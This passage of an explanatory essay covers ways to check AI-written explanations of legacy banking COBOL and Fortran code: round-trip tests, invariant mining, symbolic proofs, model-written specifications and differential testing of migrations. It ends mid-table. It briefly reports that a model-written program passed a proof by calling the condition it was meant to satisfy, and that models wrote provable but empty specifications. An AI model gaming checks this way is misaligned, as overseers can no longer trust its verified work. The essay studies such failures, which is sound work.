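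Nikita and Thiyagarajan reject round-trip tests as circular. They argue that such a test measures whether one model understands another, not whether the documentation is accurate. The second model might misread a true explanation and rebuild the wrong program, or it might guess correctly what the explanation leaves out.

A round trip can hide an omission even when the rebuilding model doesn't guess. Suppose an explanation gives the late fee as 1.5% but leaves out the width of the fee field. If the rebuilding model receives the copybook, its new COBOL will use the same field and drop the same leading digit, so the explanation will pass. Rebuilding the program in a language without fixed-width fields would expose the omission.

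In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) provide the best reply to the charge of circularity. They had a model rebuild Python functions from summaries, then compared the outputs of the rebuilt and original functions on automatically generated inputs. To check the resulting scores, two of the researchers picked the more correct of two summaries of the same function, and kept the 84 pairs on which they agreed. The rebuilding test scored the better summary higher in 96% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51% when they judged the summaries by reading them. The comparison may understate how well the two models judged, because giving both summaries the same score would count as wrong.

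Dristi and Dwyer then replaced the rebuilding model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two others. Correctness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only about 0.04 to 0.06 on average, and the ranking of the summaries stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. The scores should have changed more if the test mainly measured how well one particular model guesses what another model's summary means. However, all three models could be making the same guesses, and short Python functions give them plenty to guess from. The odd exceptions in a bank's software are harder to guess, so a round trip should be more informative there, but none of these studies tried it on COBOL.

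Using several models in each role helps find the cause of a failure. If every model rebuilds the wrong program from one explanation, the explanation is probably at fault, but if only one does, that model probably misread it. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) used a similar design in which 14 models described logical expressions and the same 14 rebuilt them. The best model for each role depended on the kind of material, so the best pair for Python may not be the best for COBOL.

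It also helps if the second model can't see the original. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *claimcheck*, using specifications in languages that a computer can check. One model translated a specification into English without seeing the requirement behind it, and another compared the translation with the requirement. This was 8.2 to 9.8 points more accurate than asking one model to compare the specification and the requirement directly. Part of the gain came from better instructions, and the rest almost disappeared with the strongest judge in a variant of the test. Hiding the original takes little effort, but it may help less as models improve.

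There are few round-trip results for legacy code. MITRE listed round-trip evaluation as a target for 2025. Its *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion* describes how models produce documentation from both the old code and the converted code, but gives no scores. The test would be especially relevant to projects like the one in *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), where a plain-language specification is the only link between the old program and the new one, so a round trip tests the same steps as the migration.

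An owner can also test the model by changing the program. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) describes making small changes to what code does and checking whether the model's summary changes to match. In some cases, a model missed the change and described what such code usually does. A bank could copy its late-fee program, change the 30 days to 45 in the copy, and ask for a new explanation. If the explanation still mentions 30 days, the bank has reason to distrust the model's other explanations.

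### How many tests are enough?

Running the program gives reliable answers, but only for the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is late and has a balance large enough to overflow the fee field. The probability that n randomly chosen accounts include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If one account in 10,000 reveals the fault, testing 1,000 randomly chosen accounts has only a 9.5% chance of finding it, so the false claim that late accounts pay 1.5% would probably pass all 1,000 tests. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, the tester needs about 30,000 accounts, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

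A tester who knows the field's width needs only one test, a late account with a balance of 66,666.67, which is one cent over the limit. Ordinary software can suggest many such tests by listing the field widths and the constants in IF statements. For the late-fee job, it would suggest accounts 30 and 31 days late, accounts of type 07 and of other types, and balances on either side of the limit. An owner should run these tests first because faults often occur at boundaries.

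Random tests are still worth running because they can find faults that nobody thought to look for. They also allow the tester to estimate how often a claim could be wrong after it has passed every test. Let p be the unknown share of accounts for which the claim is false. The probability that n random accounts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

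(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the claim is false for no more than about 0.3% of accounts. At a bank with a million accounts, that still allows about 3,000 wrong fees. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The 3/n rule holds only if the tester chooses the accounts independently and at random from the population that the claim covers. A thousand accounts from June don't establish the bound for a program that applies a special rule in December. Boundary tests don't count toward n because the tester chose them deliberately. The program, its settings and the mix of accounts must also stay the same afterward, and the comparison must detect every wrong result. If a test fails and the tester corrects the claim, the tester must restart the count with new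 accounts, because the corrected claim was written to fit the old ones.

The 95% applies to each claim separately, so if an explanation contains 100 claims that are each false for 0.3% of accounts, about five of them will pass all 1,000 random tests.

The 3/n rule limits the share of accounts with wrong fees, not the share of money they hold. The overflow affects only accounts with large balances, so a fault in one account in 10,000 could involve a much larger share of the bank's fees. The bank can instead choose accounts at random in proportion to their balances, so that an account with 100,000 is a hundred times as likely to be tested as one with 1,000. If 1,000 accounts chosen this way all pass, the bank can be 95% confident that accounts with wrong fees hold no more than about 0.3% of the total balance.

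## Deriving specifications independently and proving claims

Tests built from an explanation's claims can easily miss a rule that the explanation leaves out. The program's owner can look for such gaps by getting a second account of the program from a source that has never seen the explanation. The most useful kind is a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, separate from its code. If the specification and the explanation conflict, at least one is wrong, and if a rule appears only in the specification, the explanation may be incomplete.

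The comparison is weak evidence unless the second account is independent. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one AI model turn the numerical entry criteria for a clinical trial, such as an age limit, into a formal condition. A second model wrote a program to apply the same criteria, and other software tried to prove that the program met the condition. When both models received the same list of facts, extracted beforehand, the proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 trials. The proof would not have caught any mistake in that list, since both models relied on it.

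Maji then had two copies of GPT-4.1-mini read the original text separately. They agreed on 59.3% of the trials he could score and gave incompatible limits on 26.4%. A newer pair of models agreed on 34.4%. Some of the disagreement probably came from the instructions, which told one model to stay literal and the other to infer limits the text only implied. When a weaker model took the second role, one program passed because it called the condition it was supposed to satisfy.

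### Learning rules from recorded runs

Specification mining automatically derives likely specifications from a program's code or recorded runs, so it doesn't need an explanation of the program. Ammons, Bodík and Larus named the technique in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They wanted to find rules for using shared libraries of code, such as "a program that opens a network connection must later close it." Their tool recorded the calls that running programs made, grouped those that dealt with the same connection or other object, and built a diagram of the usual sequences. It then removed the rarest steps, on the assumption that common behavior is usually correct.

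When tested on 16 programs for X11, a system for displaying windows on a screen, this method produced a rule about copying and pasting that closely matched the one in the written manual. Five of the programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three used the copy-and-paste mechanism for a purpose the manual omitted. An expert still had to inspect the recordings of 12 programs and remove the rare steps by hand because there was so little data.

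Removing rare steps makes sense for someone who wants to know how programs *should* behave, but not for the owner of a legacy system. The owner needs to know what the program actually does, including an exception that affects only three pensioners a year.

Daikon, a tool that Ernst and others first described in 1999, suits that owner better because it drops a rule as soon as one recorded case breaks it. It looks for invariants, the kind of always-true condition that Staats and colleagues asked students to judge. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, explain the method, which has four steps:

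1. Run the program on many inputs and record the values of its variables at chosen points, usually the start and end of each procedure.
2. Propose invariants by filling in templates with every suitable combination of variables. The templates include "x is always a," "x is between a and b," "x is never 0," "x is less than y" and "y = ax + b."
3. Check each proposal against the recorded values one at a time, and discard it at the first value that breaks it.
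4. Report a surviving proposal only if it is unlikely to have survived by chance.

The last step uses a probability test. Suppose that a variable's values fall in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but 0 never appears in the recordings. If all r values were equally likely, the probability of missing 0 in s recordings would be

(1 − 1/r)ˢ.

With r = 100, there is a 37% chance of missing 0 in 100 recordings, so Daikon would not report that the variable is never 0. After 459 recordings the chance falls below 1%, the limit Ernst and colleagues used, so Daikon would report it.

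Ernst and colleagues use the 1% limit only to decide which invariants are worth showing to a programmer; it is not the probability that an invariant is false. Real values are rarely all equally likely, and if a variable is 0 only in December, the claim that it is never 0 will pass the test on any number of recordings from June. Many coincidences also pass when there are many proposals. If a million proposals each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 10,000 would pass, so the researchers recommended a much smaller limit for practical use.

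One experiment with Daikon shows how a mined specification can correct a mistaken account of a program. Two programmers had to add a feature to 563 lines of C with no comments or documentation. After studying the code, they believed that a certain loop always ran at least once. Daikon's invariants, mined from 100 test runs, allowed for cases where it didn't. The programmers looked up the recorded values responsible and found that the program was writing past the end of an array, a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite 5,542 tests. The same comparison would work on a mistaken account written by an AI model.

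### A mined rule that repeats the mistake

Daikon doesn't read COBOL, but it accepts tables of data as well as recordings from programs, so a bank could export its accounts with the fees the overnight job stored. Suppose it exports these four accounts, all of type 01. A real export would need many more, but four are enough to show the calculation.

| Days late | Balance | Stored fee |
|---|---|---|
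| 31 | 200.00 | 3.00 |
| 45 | 1,000.00 | 15.00 |
| 60 | 4,000.00 | 60.00 |
| 90 | 20,000.00 | 300.00 |

For the template fee = a × balance + b, the first two accounts determine both unknowns:

a = (15 − 3) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.015

b = 3 − 0.015 × 200 = 0

The other two accounts fit, so Daikon keeps the rule "the fee equals 1.5% of the balance". The rule matches the AI model's false summary, even though Daikon wasn't given the summary and ignores the meaning of names. The model's error came from lacking information about the field's width, and Daikon's came from recordings that contained only small, round balances. Either a balance of 100,000.00 with its stored fee of 500.00 or a balance of 1,001.00 with its stored fee of 15.01 would have eliminated the rule.

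In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su describe false rules as a common problem for mining tools, which all generalize from the runs that were recorded. Mined rules often contain clues about what those recordings lack. When Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a program that adds up a list of numbers, it reported that every list had between 7 and 13 entries, which was true of their test lists but had nothing to do with the program. If Daikon reports that no balance exceeds 20,000, the bank should check whether any real balances do and, if so, record runs that include them.

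With enough large balances, Daikon would no longer report the 1.5% rule and might instead report that the fee never exceeds 999.99. It reports such limits when values are spread fairly evenly and then stop abruptly, as the fees would at the largest value the field can hold. That limit would contradict the summary, since 1.5% of 100,000 is 1,500, and would lead a reviewer to check the field's width.

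Accounts of type 07 need a different approach because a single equation can't cover both them and the other accounts. By 2007, Daikon had 75 kinds of invariant and could report conditional ones, such as "if the type is 07, the fee is 25" (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, 2007). Apart from a few built-in conditions, a person or another tool has to supply the "if" part. The program's IF statements are an obvious place to find it.

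### Proving a claim for every input

Mining and testing both rely on samples, so even a thousand successful random tests only put a probable upper limit on how often a claim is false. A proof can cover every input, but it requires translating the claim into a formal condition and using a tool to check that condition on every path through the program.

One such technique is *symbolic execution*, which runs the program on symbols instead of particular values. In the late-fee job, let B stand for any balance. Each of the two IF statements can turn out either way, so there are four paths. With IBM's compiler, they store these fees:

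| Days late | Account type | Stored fee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | Not 07 | 0 |
| More than 30 | Not 07 | 1.5% of B, cut off to the cent, with any thousands dropped |
| 30 or fewer | 07 | 25 |
| More than 30 | 07 | 25 |

The claim that late accounts of types other than 07 pay 1.5%, truncated to the cent, formally means that for every account more than 30 days late whose type is not 07, the stored fee equals 0.015 × B, truncated to two decimal places. A *solver*, software that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, looks for an account that breaks this condition. It will find one, such as an account with a balance of 66,666.67, whose stored fee is zero.

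If someone corrects the claim to cover only balances up to 66,666.66, the solver can prove that no counterexample exists. This proof covers 6,666,667 balances and 969 numbers of days late, or about 6.5 billion combinations, for every account type except 07. The claim that type 07 customers pay 25 for being late is even easier to settle. It implies that type 07 customers who have paid on time pay nothing, but the third path stores 25 for them.

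*Program verifiers* try to prove that code meets conditions written alongside it. A *precondition* states what must be true when a piece of code starts, and a *postcondition* states what must be true when it finishes. The verifier tries to show that whenever the precondition holds, the postcondition will hold too.

The result is reliable only if the tool describes COBOL accurately. If the description treats LATE-FEE as a number with no maximum size, the solver will find no overflow and will accept the false claim for every balance. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, shows that this problem arises in practice with his company's tool, which tries to prove that COBOL programs are equivalent to their Python translations. The tool's main description of COBOL leaves out overflow, rounding and the loss of surplus decimals, although a separate check flags possible overflows. When Blain ran 49 programs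 that an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent, 24 gave a different result from the one in the proof. A bank should therefore run the original program on some inputs even after a successful proof.

### What gets in the way of a proof

No tool can decide every claim about every program. The best-known example is whether a program will ever stop, a problem computer scientists call *undecidable* because no tool can answer it correctly for all programs. A program with a fixed amount of storage has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a tool could check them all, but there are usually far too many, and the tool may run out of time before it settles the claim.

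Loops cause much of the difficulty. The late-fee paragraph has four paths for one account, so a job that processes ten accounts has 4¹⁰, or about a million. A verifier can avoid following each path if it has an invariant for the loop, such as "every account processed so far has the correct fee." It proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. Somebody has to think of the invariant, but mining can suggest candidates. Ernst and colleagues describe an experiment on Java programs in which a verifier could prove over 95% of the properties that Daikon proposed, and the proposals included over 90% of those the verifier needed. Mining supplies the guesses and proof removes false ones, so neither step requires trust in an AI model's explanation.

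Calls to other software are another obstacle. If the late-fee job gets the balance from a database, the tool needs information about what the database can return. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes how tools that examine a function in isolation can raise false alarms because they lack this information.

In Blain's tests, one current tool could handle little COBOL. It could not formally express any result from 1,563 of the 2,345 programs he tried, because of features such as loops, file handling and database commands. It proved 606 programs equivalent to their translations, but 540 of these take no input, so running each once would have covered every case. Only 14 proofs covered a range of inputs that affected a proved result. In two public business applications, one of which was Amazon's CardDemo, the tool could model only one of 712 paragraphs. The tool is small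 and new, and a better one might do much more, but it would be a mistake to assume that a bank's batch jobs are ready for proof.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes getting around the shortage of tools by having an AI model translate the program into a language that already has a mature verifier, then running the verifier on the translation. The paper warns against treating the result as a complete proof about the original program. If the model overlooks the width of LATE-FEE during translation, the proof will have the same gap as the explanation.

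### When the formal condition means something else

Somebody also has to translate the claim into a formal specification, and English is often ambiguous. "Accounts over a month late" could mean more than 28, 30 or 31 days. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes how a wrong reading can make correct code fail a check or let faulty code pass. Similarly, if a claim in an explanation is misread, a true claim may fail or a false one may pass.

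A condition can also be true but too weak. Suppose a model translates "late accounts pay 1.5%" into "for accounts of types other than 07, the fee is never more than 1.5% of the balance." This is true on every path because dropping digits only makes the fee smaller, so a tool that models the field correctly will prove it. But a program that charged everyone zero would also satisfy the condition. A manager who sees "proved" beside the original sentence will believe that large accounts pay 1.5%.

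Amster and colleagues give a similar example, a condition that uses every word of its requirement but that a program can satisfy by returning zero. Their claimcheck tool can reveal the problem by translating conditions back into English. An owner can then quickly compare "never more than 1.5%" with "1.5%," and should do so before paying for any proof.

### How strong are the specifications that models write?

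Language models can now write formal conditions directly from code. Researchers judge these conditions by their correctness and strength. A condition is correct if the original program never breaks it. Strength is harder to measure, so researchers make small changes to the program and count how many altered versions break the condition. A condition that accepts every altered version is probably very weak.

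Four altered versions of the late-fee job illustrate how this would work. One charges the fee after 45 days instead of 30, one charges 2% instead of 1.5%, one leaves out the charge for type 07, and one charges accounts that are exactly 30 days late.

| Specification | Altered versions rejected |
|---|---|
| The fee is between 0 and 999.99 | None |
| Accounts 30 or fewer days late pay nothing, unless they are type 07 | 1 (exactly 30 days) |
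| Type 07 pays 25; other accounts more than 30 days late pay 1.5%, cut off to the cent, on balances up to 66,666.66 | 3 (45 days, 2%, no type 07 charge) |
| Both of the previous two | 4 |

All four specifications are true of the original program. The last rejects every altered version, but it leaves out what happens above 66,666.66. A fifth version with a wider fee field would satisfy it and charge some customers over a thousand more than the original. A perfect score therefore depends on which changes somebody thought to make.

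In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) used this method on postconditions for 420 Python and Java functions from real projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the function's own tests never broke it, which is an easier standard than proof. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct set 63% of the time, but only 21% of its sets were also strong enough to reject every altered version. GPT-5 wrote a correct set less often (48%) but met the stricter standard more often (26%).

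In a sample of 50 cases where postconditions failed to reject altered code, 78% of the failures occurred because the postconditions specified too little about the function's return value. They might give its type or a rough range but not how to calculate it. In a sample of incorrect postconditions, just over half misused the specification language, an error that tools often detect. About a third described behavior that neither the code nor its documentation supported.

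Success fell sharply with length. When Claude received only the code, it met the stricter standard for 39% of functions under 20 lines and for 8% of those with 40 lines or more. Both models are now over a year old, so newer ones may do better, but an average COBOL program has about 600 lines, 15 times as many as a 40-line function.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower scores on 164 short programming problems. A specification had to accept every correct output in the tests and reject wrong outputs from altered programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems and the worst on 1.2%. However, a model had to write a proof to show that a specification accepted an output. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model completed these proofs for only 50 problems, close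 to Gemini's 46 with its own specifications. A failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or just that the model couldn't find the proof, so the paper treats failures as inconclusive, and an owner should too.

Specifications that researchers have already filtered score much higher. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered programs, or about 99%. The project had removed weak specifications before publishing the set, so this rate does not indicate what a model will produce on its first attempt. The paper also notes that the rate measures how tight a specification is, not whether it is correct.

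The count of rejected versions has other weaknesses. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), two of 33 altered versions of a small function behave exactly like the original, so no correct specification can reject them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that rejecting an altered version shows only that the specification ruled out at least one wrong output.

Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a more principled test of whether a proved statement is informative. They keep a function's published interface (the inputs it accepts and the type of result it returns) and replace everything else. If the statement can still be proved, it gives no information about what this particular function does. For example, a model wrote that the result of one function is "no longer than the input." The function returns text, and the length of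 any text is defined as zero in that language, so the statement is true of every function that returns text.

Three models produced such empty but proved statements for about a third of 150 functions. The researchers then changed how the functions behaved to see which statements became false. This happened to 64.8% of the informative statements, 15.3% of the proved statements that the tool could not classify as informative or empty, and none of the empty ones. An owner should therefore accept a proved claim as documentation only if it would be false for some plausible alternative program.

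### Why a link to the code is not enough

Most companies that extract business rules from COBOL link each rule to the code behind it, a practice known as *traceability*, instead of proving the rules. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes such a system for COBOL and PL/I, another old mainframe language, and reports a test on 3.4 million lines of code from a financial company.

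Ordinary software first parses the code and traces how control and data move through it. An OpenAI model receives these facts in a structured form and writes the rules. Other software then checks that each rule has all its required parts and that every program, paragraph, copybook and field it mentions exists. The system links each rule to the supporting code, and analysts accept or correct the rule.

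Experts sampled 158 of the 881 programs and compiled a reference set of 984 business rules. They judged 93% of the sampled AI rules correct. At that rate, about 69 rules in a set of 984 would be false. Kalohia lists missing rules among the system's failures but doesn't report how many there were, so the system's coverage is unknown.

The system cut the time for analysis from 10,886 hours to 3,320, but it made 5,950 errors, compared with 5,492 for manual analysis. The paper divides errors by lines of code to get rates well under 1%, but the system averaged nearly seven errors per program. The paper doesn't define an error, so some may be trivial. Kalohia has an interest in the result, since he co-wrote *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code and PL/I* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025), which promotes a similar product for the software company EPAM.

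Checking that links work catches rules about paragraphs or fields that the model has invented, but a false rule can still pass. For example, the rule "type 07 customers pay 25 for being late" links to the paragraph SET-LATE-FEE and the fields ACCT-TYPE and LATE-FEE. It passes because all three exist and are relevant. The false rule "accounts 30 or more days late pay a fee" would also pass with a link to the same paragraph, because the link only identifies the code that the rule is about.

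The link may also lead to only part of the evidence. A reviewer who follows it to SET-LATE-FEE will find a 1.5% calculation and may approve the rule without seeing the field's width, which is in a copybook, or any paragraph elsewhere that waives small fees. Kalohia acknowledges that traceability can't ensure correctness, and he requires human review of every rule before use.

Links speed up that review. An owner can also search for omissions by listing the paragraphs that no rule links to. Some of these will be routine housekeeping, but one might contain an exception that the model overlooked.

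A better approach is to link each rule to something that would fail if the rule were false. DocAuth, a documentation tool by Jiang and colleagues, publishes a sentence only with a proved formal property and an alternative function for which that property is false. Owners of COBOL systems can't yet expect a proof for most rules, but they can attach a test, such as the run on a punctual type 07 account that disproved the rule about late type 07 customers.

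## Comparing the old system with its replacement

An owner who replaces a legacy system can check the new program with *differential testing*, in which a tester gives both programs the same inputs and examines every difference in their outputs. Nobody has to split an explanation into claims or predict a fee from it, so a computer can compare millions of results overnight. Matching outputs are evidence that the new program does what the old one did. They may also be evidence for the explanation, depending on what the programmers worked from when they wrote the new program.

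*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using the method on C compilers. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and compared the results. Comparing printouts was much easier than following every step by hand to work out what a random program should print. When the results differed, at least one compiler probably had a bug, though the difference alone didn't show which. Most of the bugs were in the compilers the team was using for comparison.

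McKeeman also recommended the method for retiring an old compiler. The tester flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, even a correct one, because customers have come to rely on the old behavior. A bank replacing its late-fee job is in the same position, so the old program serves as the oracle even where it is wrong. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes a similar practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of the same software on the same input.

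### Recordings and parallel runs

A tester can record what the old program does and check the new one against the recordings later, so the two don't have to run at the same time. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, explains the usual procedure, called characterization testing. A developer runs the code, looks at the output and approves it, and any later run that gives a different output fails. Leth thinks this works well for legacy code that somebody is about to reorganize, because the program's present behavior is then the specification. He decided against it for his own software, which searched a food journal for likely causes of symptoms, because nobody knew the right answers and the tests would have counted any existing mistakes as correct.

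The approval step is risky for a bank. A developer who sees a fee of 500 on a balance of 100,000 may assume the recording is wrong and change it to 1,500. The test then compares the new program with the developer's idea of the policy. It is better to keep every recording as the old program produced it and list the suspicious ones separately.

The bank should make plenty of recordings before it switches off the old system, because they remain useful afterward. Each recording needs the inputs, the outputs, the date of the run, the settings, and the contents of any files or database records that the program read. IBM's *COBOL Migration Portal* describes a tool that records and replays mainframe transactions and batch programs. If a test can't reach the real database, a stand-in can return the recorded answers. Hans and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test for COBOL. Their system generates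 tests for the old program, with stand-ins for its files and other resources, and uses them to check a Java translation.

In a *parallel run*, both systems process the same live work for weeks or months. The bank keeps using the old system's results, and its staff compare them with the new system's. Live work includes odd cases that nobody would think to invent, and includes them as often as they really occur. But a parallel run is awkward to arrange. If both systems sent out payments, people would get paid twice, so the bank has to hold back everything the new system would send. Differences can also accumulate, because a wrong fee on Monday may change the balance that the new system starts from on Tuesday. Copying the old system's data into the new one every night prevents this, but it also hides any error that takes several days to build up.

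### Choosing the inputs

McKeeman found that the quality of the inputs mattered a great deal, and he ranked them in seven levels, from random characters to programs that resembled real ones. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, which splits the text into words and symbols. A bank's job might also reject a file of random characters at its first check and never calculate a fee. The tester needs records with the right layout, and then records whose fields make sense together, with an account type that exists, for example. McKeeman also made small changes to each test, such as deleting a word, because almost valid inputs are more likely to cause a crash.

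Settings are inputs too, and testers often forget them. When McKeeman's team began generating random settings for a compiler, the first test showed that the compiler couldn't compile its own files. For a batch job, the equivalent settings are the run date, the configuration and any options in the job schedule.

Testers often measure how much of a program their inputs reach. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that run at least once. A branch is one possible outcome of a condition, so an IF statement has two, and *branch coverage* is the share of branches taken at least once. *SEDCoT* (2026) compared COBOL programs with AI translations of them, using 500 altered versions of each program's sample input. The tests reached 88% of the statements but only 53% of the branches.

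No translation matched the original on all 500 inputs, which the paper presents as a sign that the tests were comprehensive. The tests were demanding, but they left nearly half of the branches untested. A hundred of the inputs contained cut-off text with non-printable characters. Failures on those inputs may not matter to an owner whose files never contain such characters.

Tests with full coverage can still miss errors. Suppose that programmers build a new late-fee program from the AI summary "Late accounts pay 1.5%; type 07 pays a flat 25 instead," and round fees to the nearest cent. A tester compares it with the old program on two accounts. Both programs charge 25 for a type 07 account that is 45 days late, and both charge nothing for a type 01 account that has paid on time. These two tests run every statement in the old paragraph and take both branches of both IF statements, but they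 reveal none of the summary's three errors.

Coverage is more useful for finding gaps. An owner can start with recorded accounts, add accounts on either side of each limit, and then look for paragraphs and branches that no input has reached. This gets harder as programs grow. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) describes a way to search for inputs that reach more of a COBOL program, and tests it on a program with 33,429 lines and 1,033 paragraphs. An earlier version had handled 4,114 lines.

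### Which differences are harmless?

A comparison can produce too many differences for anyone to read. If the bank has 200,000 late accounts, the new program's rounding will change the fee by one cent on about 100,000 of them. These differences add up to only 1,000.00, but they make it hard to find the few accounts whose fees overflow the fee field.

McKeeman had a similar problem with decimal numbers and solved it by printing only a few significant digits. A bank would do better to turn the suspected cause into a rule and check whether the rule predicts each difference exactly than to ignore every one-cent difference, which would also hide other faults of that size. Here, the tester recalculates the old fee with rounding instead of truncation and checks whether it equals the new fee. The bank can group all the accounts where the two fees match and decide once whether it wants to round. The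 remaining accounts need another explanation.

Some differences are easy to dismiss, such as the time printed at the top of a report. The order of the records may or may not matter. IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits and most other computers do the opposite, so a correct list of account codes can come out in a different order. But the next program may fail if it needs the records in the old order.

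Differences in spacing are just as hard to classify. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes a comparison of COBOL with Java that ignores them. But *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes failures in which a field was one byte short or the last line break was missing, and the systems that received the output rejected it. Whether a missing space is harmless depends on what reads the file, so the tester has to find out before setting the comparison to ignore it.

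Besides the final output, *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* compares which paragraphs each program entered, the order in which each used external resources such as a database, and the values left in the variables at the end. These extra checks can reveal a difference that happened not to affect the output. The Java version matched on every test the COBOL side accepted. However, the new program can only enter the same paragraphs if it still has them, so the method suits a close translation better than a redesign.

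Once a tester has found a real difference, it helps to make the example as small as possible. McKeeman's team automated this by trying 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a number to 1, and keeping each change that preserved the failure. This typically reduced a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few lines, though it could take over 10,000 compilations.

The same approach works on a file of a million accounts. The tester runs half of the file, keeps whichever half still shows the difference, and repeats. About 20 runs are enough to isolate one account, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The tester can then lower that account's balance step by step. At 66,666.67, the old program charges nothing and the new one charges 1,000.00. One cent lower, the old program charges 999.99 and the new one still charges 1,000.00. This jump strongly suggests that the old program's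 fee field holds only three digits before the decimal point.

### When matching outputs support the explanation

Comparing the old system with its replacement can give opposite results for the same false summary, depending on how the replacement was built. This table uses a type 01 account that is 45 days late and has a balance of 100,000. The old program charges this account 500.

| How programmers build the new program | New fee | Match? | What this shows about the summary |
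|---|---|---|---|
| From the summary alone | 1,500 | No | It is false or leaves something out |
| Line by line from the COBOL, keeping the field widths | 500 | Yes | Nothing |
| From the summary, checking the COBOL when in doubt | 500 or 1,500 | Perhaps | Little, if the fees match |
| From a corrected summary alone | 500 | Yes | The correction is probably right for accounts like this one |

A line-by-line translation copies the fault, so the new program could match the old one on every account the bank has, and the summary would still be wrong. The bank might then file the summary as the new program's documentation, and the next developer would have good reason to trust it because the project passed all its tests.

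Matching outputs are evidence that the new code behaves like the old code. They are evidence for the explanation only if the programmers wrote the new code from the explanation alone. In that case the migration is a round-trip test of the whole system, and as in a smaller round-trip test, the programmers' correct guesses can hide omissions in the explanation.

This condition is easy to break during a project. Suppose the new program charges 1,500 and the comparison fails. A programmer opens the COBOL, sees the width of the field, and changes the new code to charge 500. The programs now match, but the summary still contains the error and is no longer the only source of the new code. The bank should correct the summary first, rebuild the code from it, and then test the code on accounts that were not used in earlier tests.

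The team comparing the two systems should also keep a list of the differences between them that came from the AI's explanation. At a company like Morgan Stanley, whose developers write new programs from AI specifications, the list would give a rough count of the specification errors that the comparison could detect, as long as the developers don't consult the old code.

### Mistral's Fortran project

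Mistral's project for a European energy company included a good comparison of the old and new programs, but the comparison did not test the documents. The old program simulated underground reservoirs and had 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 and no test suite. Mistral built the comparison before it migrated any code. It added routines that saved the Fortran program's state at chosen points, including intermediate ones that the client's reservoir engineers considered critical. A test framework then loaded these checkpoints into the new C++ code and compared the numbers. In one example, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, which became the reference value for the C++ version.

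Checkpoints have two advantages over comparing only the final output. A tester can check one part of the new program before anyone has written the rest, by loading the old program's state just before that part and comparing the results just after it. Checkpoints also help locate an error, which must lie between the last checkpoint that matches and the first that doesn't. Mistral defines agreement as numerical equality, but computers round at each step of such calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Anyone who uses the method has to decide how many digits must agree.

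Mistral used over a hundred AI agents to write the documentation. They worked up from the bottom of the call graph, like the pipeline that Lei and colleagues built for COBOL, and drew on old PDF files where relevant. Another agent regularly looked for new documents, reviewed them and ordered corrections.

The numerical comparison checked the C++ code, not these documents. If a document gave the wrong purpose for the density routine, the C++ code could still produce 42.71834 as long as its author translated the Fortran correctly. The reviewing agent might have caught the mistake, but it might also have made the same one, because errors are often correlated between models.

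Mistral's first attempt at the migration shows that a translation can work without much understanding of the old program. Mistral assigned one agent to each Fortran routine, and after a week the agents had produced working C++ code. But they had copied the old program's global memory and jumps almost one for one, and Mistral's engineers thought the result looked like Fortran in C++ syntax. In a second attempt, a team of agents wrote better code but got stuck on bugs. In the final version, a person directed the agents one module at a time. The more the new code departs from the old structure, the more its writers need to understand, and the more a false document could mislead them. So the later attempts may have tested the documents slightly, but only where an agent relied on one.

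### Why OpenAI reports 97.9% and Vals AI reports 67.7%

Two benchmarks from October 2026 use hidden tests to measure how well models migrate programs, and their scores are far apart. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced an evaluation of COBOL migration. Miranda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of cases with little reasoning and 97.9% with more. The other benchmark is *Code Migration* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads it with 69.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7%.

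| | OpenAI | Vals AI |
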